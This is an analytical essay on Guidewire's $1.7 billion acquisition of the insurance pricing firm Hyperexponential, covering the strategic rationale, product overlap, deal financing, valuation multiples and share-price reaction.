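On October 27, Guidewire (2026) announced that buying Hyperexponential would position it to lead the insurance industry's move to agentic underwriting. Claims Journal reported that AI agents would work alongside underwriters to assess risks, price them and make decisions. *Guidewire to buy hyperexponential for USD $1.7 billion* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives the companies' other reasons. Hyperexponential is strong in commercial and specialty insurance, particularly in Britain, and its pricing software would join the systems that hold insurers' policies and claims. Guidewire also expects the business to add to its growth for years, and Guidewire's existing customers, more than 570 insurers, are the obvious buyers for the software.

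Aviva is a useful test of these reasons because it is a customer of both companies. The examples below assume that the same policies pass through both systems, though it isn't clear that they do. Sompo may also be a shared customer, since it is on Hyperexponential's customer list and the chief operating officer of Sompo International took part in Guidewire's *Analyst Day* (2025).

### A lead in agentic underwriting

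Guidewire could have kept developing UnderwritingCenter until it did the same work as Hyperexponential's agents, but those agents come with rating models that insurers like Aviva already use.

Hyperexponential calls its platform the first agentic underwriting workbench for commercial insurance. Even if the company was the first to launch one, hyperoperator's accuracy was still unknown.

The companies also cited a report by Celent, a research firm that covers insurance technology. According to Lagonsin, the report found that AI can lower loss ratios by using satellite images, claims histories and telematics (data from sensors in vehicles). That is a reason to expect better underwriting, but it doesn't show that Hyperexponential's customers have achieved it. The benefit also depends on the risk. A satellite image might reveal a fuel depot next to the warehouse, but not whether there are sprinklers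 inside.

Another Celent comment suggests that sales could be slow. Karlyn Carnahan, who heads its North American insurance research, said in Hyperexponential's July launch notice that most insurers think they are further along with AI than they are. An insurer that has never used an agent on a real submission is unlikely to start with one that handles the whole process. Hyperexponential can reply that its customers already use the specialist agents, so a cautious insurer could start with one that only reads documents.

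### Complex insurance, especially in Britain

Hyperexponential would give Guidewire a product for the unusual risks that PricingCenter handles less well. Many of the best-known insurers in the British specialty market are already Hyperexponential customers, and that market is small compared with the American commercial market, so its other customers matter. Lagonsin reports that they include international insurance groups, reinsurers and managing general agents.

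Hyperexponential's success in Britain may not carry over to the United States. This doubt is an inference from how the two countries regulate prices, and no named analyst or customer has raised it. An actuary at Aviva can raise the price of flood cover and publish the new model the same day. For many ordinary commercial policies, an American insurer first has to file the change with state regulators, and some states have to approve it. Being able to publish a model in a couple of clicks helps an insurer less if it then has to wait two months to use it.

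The problem is smaller in the excess and surplus market, where insurers generally don't have to file their rates. That market also takes the unusual risks that Hyperexponential designed its software for. The company already has American customers, including Markel and Bowhead.

### Linking the price to the policy and the claim

Santhirasenan said in the announcement that the companies would connect every step from submission to sale and link each risk to the insurer's whole portfolio, so that insurers could respond faster, improve their loss ratios and use their capital better.

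The simplest benefit is less retyping. Once Aviva's underwriter agrees a price for the warehouse, the details could go straight from Hyperexponential's platform into PolicyCenter, which would issue the policy. The more interesting benefit comes from feeding claims data back into pricing.

Suppose Aviva's pricing records list 1,000 insured warehouses as having sprinklers, but 250 have none, perhaps because an agent misread the brokers' emails. If a fire at any one of them would cost $1 million, those 250 clients each pay $27,451 a year when they should pay $39,216. Aviva collects about $2.9 million a year too little.

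This would take a long time to show up in the loss ratio. Under Version 3 of the warehouse model, Aviva expects about 16 fires a year in 1,000 buildings it counts as having sprinklers. It should expect about 18, with 12 in the buildings that have sprinklers and 6 in those that don't. The number of fires varies by about 4 from year to year by chance alone, so an actuary who saw 18 would have no reason to be suspicious.

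But someone inspects each building after a fire. If ClaimCenter records whether the building had sprinklers, Aviva can compare that with its pricing records. In an average year, about 6 of the 18 burned buildings would turn out to have no sprinklers. The actuary would know within a year that the records were unreliable, and could ask engineers to check the rest.

Aviva could do this without Guidewire owning Hyperexponential, by copying both sets of records into a data warehouse and matching them by policy number. Hyperexponential was already in Guidewire's partner program, and its products could exchange data with PolicyCenter. This is the most serious weakness in the argument for the link, although this is again an inference, not a customer's criticism. Santhirasenan's own July essay criticized products that combine underwriting tools with policy administration.

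Common ownership could still make the connection cheaper. An insurer that built its own connection may have to test it after each of Guidewire's cloud updates, while Guidewire could do that work once for all its customers. Guidewire would also have a reason to describe buildings the same way in both products, so that "sprinklers" means the same thing in each.

The link saves insurers IT work more than it gives them a new ability, and Guidewire has to spend money to provide it. 24/7 Wall St. reported in early December that investors were weighing the integration costs. Insurers that use only one of Guidewire's core systems would get less from the link. An insurer with PolicyCenter but another company's claims system would have to build the connection that catches the missing sprinklers.

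### Selling to Guidewire's customers

Aviva is a weaker example of this reason because it already buys from both companies. Guidewire could try to sell Hyperexponential's tools to Aviva's other divisions, but it has more to gain from an insurer that keeps its commercial policies in PolicyCenter and still prices them in Excel.

Guidewire already has a contract with such an insurer and knows its systems. That should shorten the long wait between first meeting and signature that Santhirasenan complained about in Hyperexponential's early years. An insurer that has trusted Guidewire with its policies for a decade also has less to check before buying another product from it. Santhirasenan called Guidewire the most trusted name in property and casualty insurance technology. A seller has reason to praise its buyer, but Guidewire loses few customers, which gives the claim some support.

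The figure of 570 insurers overstates the opportunity because it includes many that mainly sell car and home insurance. PricingCenter's early sales also suggest that adoption will take time, since the number of deals equals only about 2% of Guidewire's customer count.

The people who make the decision may be different too. An insurer's IT and operations managers usually have a large say in choosing a core system, but a company selling a pricing tool has to win over actuaries and underwriters. Guidewire's good relations with the managers won't help much if the actuaries and underwriters prefer their spreadsheets. Guidewire therefore has a strong reason to keep Hyperexponential's sales staff, who know both professions well.

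### What happens to PricingCenter and UnderwritingCenter

When Guidewire reported results in December 2025, Rosenbaum promoted the company's own new pricing and underwriting products, which it had launched at its customer conference. Several of them do the same jobs as Hyperexponential's.

| Job | Guidewire's product | Hyperexponential's product | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and publish rating models | PricingCenter | hx Renew | Large, though PricingCenter suits car and home insurance better |
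| Read and sort commercial submissions | UnderwritingCenter | Ingestion Agent, Triage | Very large |
| Take a submission to a priced file | UnderwritingCenter with PolicyCenter | hyperoperator | Large in purpose, but both were in limited release |
| Hold policies and claims | PolicyCenter, ClaimCenter | None | None |

Neither Rosenbaum nor Santhirasenan addressed this overlap in their October 27 statements, so what follows is inference from the two companies' products.

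Guidewire will probably keep PricingCenter. Nationwide and other insurers had only just bought it, and dropping it would make later customers wary of buying anything new from Guidewire. It would make sense to sell PricingCenter for car and home insurance and Hyperexponential's platform for complex commercial risks. Either could work for small-business insurance, which falls between the two. A large insurer that sells all of these might end up with two pricing tools from the same company and need actuaries who can use both.

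UnderwritingCenter is harder to justify keeping, because it overlaps more with Hyperexponential's software and has no established customer base to protect. Guidewire could merge the two products, perhaps keeping the UnderwritingCenter name and its clearance checks in PolicyCenter while Hyperexponential's software does the pricing. Guidewire did something similar with Quantee's software.

The price also suggests that Guidewire did not expect UnderwritingCenter to catch up soon, since it would otherwise have had little reason to pay $1.7 billion for a competitor. Until Guidewire publishes a plan, an insurer considering UnderwritingCenter would be sensible to wait, or to ask for a written promise that it can move to its replacement at no extra cost.

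### Insurers that use another core system

Some insurers price on Hyperexponential's platform but keep their policies in a system from one of Guidewire's competitors, such as Duck Creek. Until now, Hyperexponential has had good reason to work well with all of these systems. Once Guidewire owns it, it will have a parent company that would like those insurers to switch to Guidewire's core system.

This doubt is inferred from Guidewire's incentives, as no customer is on record as objecting. Guidewire is unlikely to refuse outright to connect the pricing tool to a competitor's system. More plausibly, it would neglect insurers that use other systems. It might release a new feature for PolicyCenter in March and for other systems a year later, or discount the pricing tool for insurers that also buy PolicyCenter. Each step would be easy to justify, but insurers with other core systems would gradually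 get a worse product.

Such an insurer would find it hard to leave Hyperexponential. Its actuaries may have written dozens of models for the platform. The formulas are in Python, which makes them easier to move, but the insurer would also have to move the input forms, approval rules and stored quotes.

Guidewire has good reasons to keep the platform open, at least at first, because closing it would drive away customers and some of the recurring revenue Guidewire is paying for. The sellers have an even more direct interest in keeping it open because of the $400 million in contingent consideration. If Santhirasenan and his colleagues share in that payment, each customer who leaves makes them less likely to receive it.

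Guidewire's past behavior is also fairly reassuring. It kept Hyperexponential's software on its marketplace while developing its own products. But the applications on the marketplace made PolicyCenter more useful. Keeping Hyperexponential's platform open would make competing core systems more useful, and Guidewire has less experience of doing that. The incentive from the $400 million will also end when the period for meeting the targets ends. An insurer that depends on the platform could ask for guaranteed support for its core system, and a way to export its models and quotes, at its next contract renewal.

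### Buying the software or building it

Roy and Singh's experiment showed that general AI models can already read a submission and draft a recommendation cheaply, and Guidewire itself helps insurers build their own agents. An insurer with good programmers might reasonably ask why it should pay for hyperoperator.

Hyperexponential answers that insurers have been held back by scattered information, not by AI's ability. An insurer's pricing formulas, appetite rules, authority limits and knowledge of past decisions are spread across documents, emails and separate programs, which it says is why most AI projects stop after reading and sorting submissions. Ryu made the same argument in the launch notice, saying that reading and routing are the first 20% of the work and that the harder 80% is connecting AI to prices, controls and data about the whole portfolio. Both percentages are rhetorical, and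 Ryu's firm had invested in Hyperexponential.

The description of the problem is convincing. An agent that has read every email still can't price Aviva's warehouse correctly if nobody has told it that Aviva stopped covering lithium batteries last month. But the rules and data belong to the insurer. Whichever software Aviva uses, someone there has to find them, settle contradictions between them and write them down. So a large part of Ryu's 80% is work that a customer has to do even if it buys hyperoperator.

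Hyperexponential can supply the software that applies the rules, keeps old versions and logs each decision. AI coding tools make this software cheaper to build too, but whether building it is worthwhile depends mostly on the cost of running it afterward. In an invented example, an insurer with $1 billion of premium could pay a subscription of 0.1% of premium, or $1 million a year.

| Choice | Initial cost | Yearly cost | Total over five years |
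|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribe | $0 | $1 million | $5 million |
| Build without AI tools | $4 million | $0.8 million | $8 million |
| Build with AI tools | $1 million | $0.8 million | $5 million |
| Build with AI tools that also halve the yearly cost | $1 million | $0.4 million | $3 million |

Cutting the initial cost of building software by three-quarters only brings the total cost down to that of subscribing. Most insurers would still subscribe at that point, because their own project might fail. Building becomes attractive if AI also does much of the testing, repair and security work in later years.

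The threat of customers building their own systems is greatest among large insurers, which also pay the most. At the same percentage of premium, an insurer with $10 billion of premium would pay $50 million over five years. Even if it needed a system three times as expensive as the one in the third row, it could build one for $15 million. Large insurers negotiate discounts for this reason, and they are also best able to hire the programmers.

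An insurer might also keep Hyperexponential's calculation engines, which are hard to replace safely, but build its own agent to read submissions. Guidewire would keep that customer but earn less from it.

### Faster answers for brokers, including refusals

Hyperexponential promises brokers faster decisions. On the day of the announcement, Snape asked whether the deal would bring faster refusals as well as faster quotes.

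Both are likely if insurers use the software to check whether they want a risk before an underwriter opens the broker's email. A broker seeking cover for a warehouse full of lithium batteries might get a refusal within minutes. Many brokers would prefer that to waiting a week for the same answer, especially if the client's policy is about to expire, because they could use the time to approach an insurer that covers batteries.

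A wrong refusal does more harm when it is made quickly. An underwriter worried about batteries in a warehouse may phone the broker and learn that they were removed last year. If software declines the submission first, that call may never happen. The broker can then contest the refusal only if it gives a reason specific enough to dispute.

Mistakes could also spread across the market if many insurers used the same software, though this is an inference that no broker in the coverage makes. Suppose a broker asks five insurers to cover a warehouse that is a good risk, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse is 1 in 100,000. If all five use an agent that misreads the same sentence in the same way, that chance could be as high as 1 in 10.

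The real figure should be well below 1 in 10, because insurers write their own appetite rules and some require an underwriter to confirm every refusal. Brokers can lower it further by stating important facts plainly. For example, "Sprinklers throughout, inspected in May 2026" is harder to misread than a mention of sprinklers on page 14 of an engineer's report.

### Marcus Ryu's roles at the two companies

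Marcus Ryu co-founded Guidewire in 2001 and ran it until 2019. He joined Battery Ventures in 2022, according to the firm's page *Marcus Ryu*, and is now a general partner there. He joined Hyperexponential's board when Battery invested in January 2024.

Ryu was on Guidewire's board at the time and was probably still its chairman. Fintool's *Michael Keller* dates Keller's appointment as chairman to March 2024, and Guidewire's *2024 Proxy Statement and Annual Report* (2024) lists Ryu as a former chairman.

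On June 11, 2024, Ryu told Guidewire that he would not stand for re-election, and Guidewire disclosed this three days later in its *Form 8-K* (2024). In August he offered to stay, but the board declined. His term ended at the annual meeting on December 17, 2024, so he served on both companies' boards for about eleven months.

According to the 2024 proxy statement, which Guidewire sent shareholders before that meeting, the board decided in March 2024 that Ryu counted as independent because he had not been an executive of the company since 2019. He held 10,555 Guidewire shares, roughly 0.01% of the total, including some that were about to vest. Guidewire also had to list transactions above $120,000 in which a director had a material interest. It reported one since the start of fiscal 2024, the employment of another director's daughter, and none with Hyperexponential or Battery.

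Guidewire's *Proxy Statement* (2025) lists nine directors as of October 20, 2025, and Ryu is not among them. Battery's profile still describes him as a Guidewire director, which appears to be out of date. In July 2026, Hyperexponential identified him as a general partner at Battery and a co-founder of Guidewire, but mentioned no current role at Guidewire.

Battery's profile also lists Hyperexponential as a current investment, so Battery should receive part of the purchase price. The secwatch.observer summary of the October 27 filing doesn't mention Ryu, but it is short and automated, so the filing itself may still have discussed his connection to both companies.

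## What Guidewire is paying, and where the deal stood in early December 2026

Guidewire agreed to buy all of Hyperexponential's shares for a base price of $1.7 billion in cash. It filed the terms with the US securities regulator on October 27, before the stock market opened. The final price will probably differ a little because, according to EconoTimes, it adjusts for Hyperexponential's cash, debt, working capital and certain retention amounts, which are probably payments to keep important staff.

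Such adjustments are routine. A base price normally assumes that the company has no cash and no debt. If Hyperexponential had $50 million in the bank and owed $10 million, Guidewire would pay $40 million more for the shares, but it would also get the $50 million. Working capital is mostly what customers owe a company minus what it owes its suppliers. Adjusting for it stops sellers from leaving bills unpaid for months before the sale and keeping the cash.

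### Why $400 million depends on sales

The sellers will get up to $400 million more if Hyperexponential's recurring revenue reaches agreed targets after the purchase closes. Buyers and sellers often make part of the price conditional in this way when they disagree about how fast a business will grow.

Suppose both sides think Hyperexponential is worth $2.1 billion if it meets the targets and $1.7 billion if it doesn't. If the sellers see an 80% chance of meeting them, they would value the company at $2.02 billion. If Guidewire sees a 30% chance, it would value the company at $1.82 billion, and no fixed price would satisfy both. Making the last $400 million depend on the targets lets the two sides sign without agreeing on the odds, because Guidewire then pays $2.1 billion if the company meets the targets and $1.7 billion if it doesn't.

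The arrangement could later lead managers who share in the payment to offer steep discounts to get signatures before the deadline, because annual recurring revenue (ARR) rises on the day an insurer signs a contract. Bundled sales can also cause trouble. If Guidewire sells an insurer PolicyCenter and hx Renew together for $3 million a year, someone has to decide how much of that counts toward the target. The sellers would want a large share to count, but a small share would save Guidewire money.

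### The loan

Guidewire plans to borrow $1 billion and pay the rest from its own cash. Bank of America and Citibank have committed to lend the money. According to secwatch.observer's automated summary of the filing, this is a senior secured loan, which gives the banks a claim on assets Guidewire pledges. It matures on December 2, 2029. Guidewire must start repaying the principal, at 5% a year, after the fifth full quarter following the closing.

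If the purchase closes in December 2026, those repayments will start around the middle of 2028. At $50 million a year, they will total about $75 million by the maturity date, when Guidewire will owe the remaining $925 million in a single payment.

The new loan matures exactly five years after Guidewire signed a credit agreement with Bank of America and other lenders (Guidewire, 2024). That agreement gave the company a $300 million credit line and let it add term loans later, so the new loan is probably one of these.

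Guidewire also issued $690 million of convertible notes due in 2029 (Guidewire, 2024). Investors can exchange such notes for shares, or the equivalent value, if the share price rises far enough; otherwise they get their money back. Guidewire could therefore have to pay about $1.6 billion on the two debts in a single year.

Guidewire had $1.22 billion of cash and investments at the end of July 2026, so paying $700 million toward the purchase would leave about $520 million. The business generated $390 million of cash in fiscal 2026. Three more years at that rate would just cover both debts if Guidewire bought back no shares and did not have to pay the extra $400 million, but it spent $606 million on buybacks in fiscal 2026. Guidewire will more likely refinance part of the debt, which companies with steady subscription income can usually do.

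EconoTimes also reports that the purchase has no closing conditions and doesn't depend on the loan. These terms give the sellers unusual certainty, since large acquisitions often have to wait for a regulator's approval, but they leave Guidewire with more risk. If the banks failed to lend the $1 billion, Guidewire would still be about $180 million short after using all its cash and its whole credit line. The risk looks small, because the banks' commitment has only limited conditions.

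### About 21 times recurring revenue

Guidewire's first growth forecast makes it possible to estimate Hyperexponential's ARR. Guidewire expects the purchase to add at least 650 basis points, or 6.5 percentage points, to its ARR growth in fiscal 2027. Its ARR on July 31, 2026 was $1.242 billion, so:

ARR added = 0.065 × $1,242 million = $81 million

Base price / ARR = $1,700 million / $81 million = 21

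Full price / ARR = $2,100 million / $81 million = 26

These multiples are rough because the forecast is a minimum. If the purchase added 7.5 points instead, Hyperexponential's ARR would be $93 million and the base price would be 18 times that.

The timing, however, makes the price higher relative to current ARR. Fiscal 2027 ends on July 31, 2027, so the $81 million should include contracts that Hyperexponential signs in the nine months after the announcement. If we assume, for illustration, that its ARR is growing by 40% a year, it was about $63 million when Guidewire agreed to the deal in October 2026, and the base price would be 27 times that.

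The multiple of 26 for the full price is probably too high, because Guidewire pays the full $2.1 billion only if annual recurring revenue (ARR) reaches the targets, and by then ARR should be well above $81 million. If the top target were $150 million, for example, the full price would be 14 times ARR.

The estimated ARR of $81 million is about 0.11% of the $75 billion in premium that customers handle on Hyperexponential's platform. At that rate, the software would cost about $36 a year on the $33,333 warehouse policy. The ARR and premium figures are a year apart, and the premium may include business that insurers haven't moved to the platform yet, but a fee of this size is plausible. It is also small compared with what a pricing mistake can cost an insurer.

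### How that compares with Guidewire and with the money raised

Investors value Guidewire itself at a much lower multiple. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Guidewire Software (GWRE) Stock Price, News & Analysis* lists a market value of $12.6 billion at a share price of $150.26 on December 3, which implies about 84 million shares. On October 26, the day before the announcement, chief executive Mike Rosenbaum sold some shares at an average of $187.19, a price that valued the company at about $15.7 billion.

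Guidewire's cash and investments exceeded its convertible notes by about $530 million, so investors were valuing the business itself at about $15.2 billion. That was 12 times its July 2026 ARR and 10 times the roughly $1.455 billion of ARR it expected by July 2027 without the purchase. The second multiple is the fairer comparison because the estimate for Hyperexponential also uses July 2027. Guidewire is paying about twice as much for each dollar of Hyperexponential's ARR as investors were paying for each dollar of Guidewire's.

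The price can be reasonable if Hyperexponential grows much faster, but current profits can't justify it. An 8% annual return on the $1.7 billion would be $136 million a year. To earn that with an eventual operating margin of 35%, Hyperexponential would need about $390 million of ARR, nearly five times the $81 million. Extra sales of Guidewire's core systems could make up part of the difference.

Hyperexponential had raised about $91 million in its two large funding rounds, and the base price is almost 19 times that amount. That multiple is not the investors' return, because they owned only part of the company. A fund with 10% of the shares would get about $170 million, whatever it had paid for them.

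The comparison is more useful for weighing whether to buy or build. Hyperexponential developed its software with $91 million and its customers' fees, so Guidewire could probably have written something similar for far less than $1.7 billion. Guidewire is paying mostly for Hyperexponential's customers, the people who serve them and the time saved.

### What 1.5 points of organic growth means

Guidewire also forecasts that Hyperexponential will add at least 1.5 percentage points to organic ARR growth from fiscal 2028. If Guidewire reaches its own forecast for July 2027 and Hyperexponential adds $81 million, the combined ARR will be about $1.536 billion, and 1.5% of that is about $23 million.

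On the simpler of two possible readings, the forecast is that Hyperexponential's new sales will add $23 million of ARR in fiscal 2028, increasing the company's ARR by 28%.

The other reading is that the combined company grows 1.5 points faster than Guidewire would have grown alone. That is more demanding, because Hyperexponential has to match Guidewire's growth rate before it can raise the average. If g is the growth rate of Guidewire's existing business and h is Hyperexponential's, then:

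(1,455g + 81h) / 1,536 = g + 0.015

h = g + 0.015 × 1,536 / 81 = g + 0.284

Guidewire's ARR forecast implies that its existing business will grow 17.1% in fiscal 2027, or about 18% after adjusting for exchange rates. If the existing business grew 17.1% again in fiscal 2028, Hyperexponential would have to grow by about 46%, adding $37 million.

The difference matters a great deal to whether the price was sensible. The table assumes that Hyperexponential keeps growing at the same rate for three years:

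| Date | ARR at 28% growth | Base price / ARR | ARR at 46% growth | Base price / ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | $81 million | 21 | $81 million | 21 |
| July 2028 | $104 million | 16 | $118 million | 14 |
| July 2029 | $133 million | 13 | $173 million | 10 |
| July 2030 | $170 million | 10 | $252 million | 7 |

With 46% growth, the base price would fall to 10 times Hyperexponential's ARR, Guidewire's own multiple, by July 2029. With 28% growth, that would take a year longer. The faster growth would also make Guidewire more likely to owe some or all of the $400 million. If it owed the full amount, the total price would be 12 times Hyperexponential's ARR in July 2029.

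Either rate would be hard to sustain, since Hyperexponential already serves many of London's best-known specialty insurers. But both forecasts are minimums, and companies usually publish minimums they expect to beat.

### The share price after October 27

On the day of the announcement, 24/7 Wall St. wrote that the added 6.5 points "resets the growth math" for investors. Guidewire's headline ARR growth for fiscal 2027 should now be about 24% instead of about 17%, but the company is buying the difference with cash and debt. The forecast gave investors no new reason to think that Guidewire's existing business would grow faster.

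Guidewire's shares fell sharply over the following week. Jones (2026), in *Insider Selling*, lists the prices at which Rosenbaum sold small blocks of shares, usually once a week. Rosenbaum had arranged the November 2 sale in advance, so it reveals nothing about his opinion of the deal, but the prices give a rough history:

| Date | Share price | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 31 | $204.44 | Three days before annual results |
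| September 8 | $160.52 | Five days after annual results |
| September 28 | $142.65 | |
| October 19 | $167.90 | |
| October 26 | $187.19 | Last trading day before the announcement |
| November 2 | $160.16 | Six days after the announcement |
| December 3 | $150.26 | First-quarter results due after the market closed |

The last price is 24/7 Wall St.'s figure for December 3, and the others are averages from Rosenbaum's sales.

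Guidewire's share price fell by $27.03, or 14%, between October 26 and November 2. Jones gives no reason for the fall. The deal is an obvious possible cause, but it's unlikely to explain all of it. With 84 million shares, Guidewire lost about $2.3 billion in market value. If investors had decided that Hyperexponential was worthless, they would have expected Guidewire to lose only the base price of $1.7 billion, or about $20 a share, because a worthless company wouldn't earn the $400 million.

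The deal could explain the whole fall only if it also changed investors' view of Guidewire's existing business. For example, they might have taken the high price as a sign that UnderwritingCenter was doing badly or that growth from core systems was about to slow.

Guidewire's share price had risen before the announcement, by 11% in the week to October 26 and by 31% in the four weeks before it. Some of the later fall may have come from investors selling after a quick gain. The November 2 price was only 5% below the October 19 price.

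Guidewire's shares had moved by more than 5% 39 times in a year, according to StockStory's *Why Guidewire Software (GWRE) Shares Are Falling Today* (2026). The biggest recent fall, 20.6% on September 4, came almost eight weeks before the deal. StockStory attributed it to Guidewire's forecast of about $375 million in revenue for the next quarter, below the $387.6 million analysts had expected. The change in share price from August to December includes that fall, so it can't all be attributed to the Hyperexponential deal.

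On December 3, 24/7 Wall St. put analysts' price target for Guidewire at $211.07, about 40% above the share price. Analysts can be slow to revise their targets, so some of the targets behind this figure may predate the deal.

### The December 3 results

Guidewire (2026) reported results for its August–October quarter on December 3. Revenue was $381 million, about 15% more than a year earlier and above the $376 million analysts expected, according to 24/7 Wall St. Revenue from subscriptions and support rose 29%. Chief financial officer Jeff Cooper said annual recurring revenue (ARR), revenue and operating income had all exceeded the top of the company's forecasts.

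Guidewire's revenue beat analysts' estimate by $5 million, but only because they had lowered it after September. Revenue would have missed the earlier estimate by almost $7 million.

Guidewire's annual recurring revenue reached $1.26 billion, none of it from Hyperexponential, which Guidewire didn't yet own. Guidewire still needed to add about $195 million in the remaining nine months to reach the midpoint of its September forecast.

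Guidewire forecast full-year revenue of $1.70 billion to $1.72 billion, again without Hyperexponential. The purchase should add much less to revenue than to ARR in fiscal 2027, because ARR includes a whole year of each contract while revenue includes only the months after the closing. If the purchase closes in mid-December and Hyperexponential's ARR averages $73 million until the end of July, Guidewire will receive about seven and a half months of that, or roughly $45 million, which is less than 3% of its revenue forecast.

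24/7 Wall St. also reported that the purchase would reduce Guidewire's adjusted operating income by about $15 million. In January 2024, Hyperexponential described itself as profitable, so it may have since started spending more on staff and AI than it earns. The $15 million could also include some of the cost of combining the two businesses.

Operating income excludes interest, so the loan will reduce shareholders' earnings further. At a hypothetical interest rate of 6%, a $1 billion loan would cost $60 million a year, or about 70 cents a share before tax. That is four times the expected reduction in operating income. Guidewire's adjusted earnings were 90 cents a share in the August-to-October quarter. The company will also lose the interest it had been earning on the $700 million of cash.

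The shares fell again after the results. 24/7 Wall St. reported that investors were weighing the integration costs and lower operating income resulting from the deal. The second-quarter forecast was a separate cause for disappointment. *Versicherungs-Software im Fokus* (IT-Times, 2026), a German report, says in its headline that Guidewire beat first-quarter expectations but dampened those for the second. A weak quarterly forecast had also set off September's fall.

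24/7 Wall St. also linked Guidewire's negative free cash flow in the quarter to the acquisition. Free cash flow is the cash left after a company pays its running costs and buys equipment. The acquisition can explain little of the shortfall, because the quarter ended on October 31, four days after the announcement. Guidewire might have owed fees to lawyers and bankers by then, but it had not yet paid the $1.7 billion for Hyperexponential.

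In October, Guidewire expected to close the purchase in its second fiscal quarter, which runs from November to January. On December 3 the purchase was still pending, and Guidewire expected to complete it that month.
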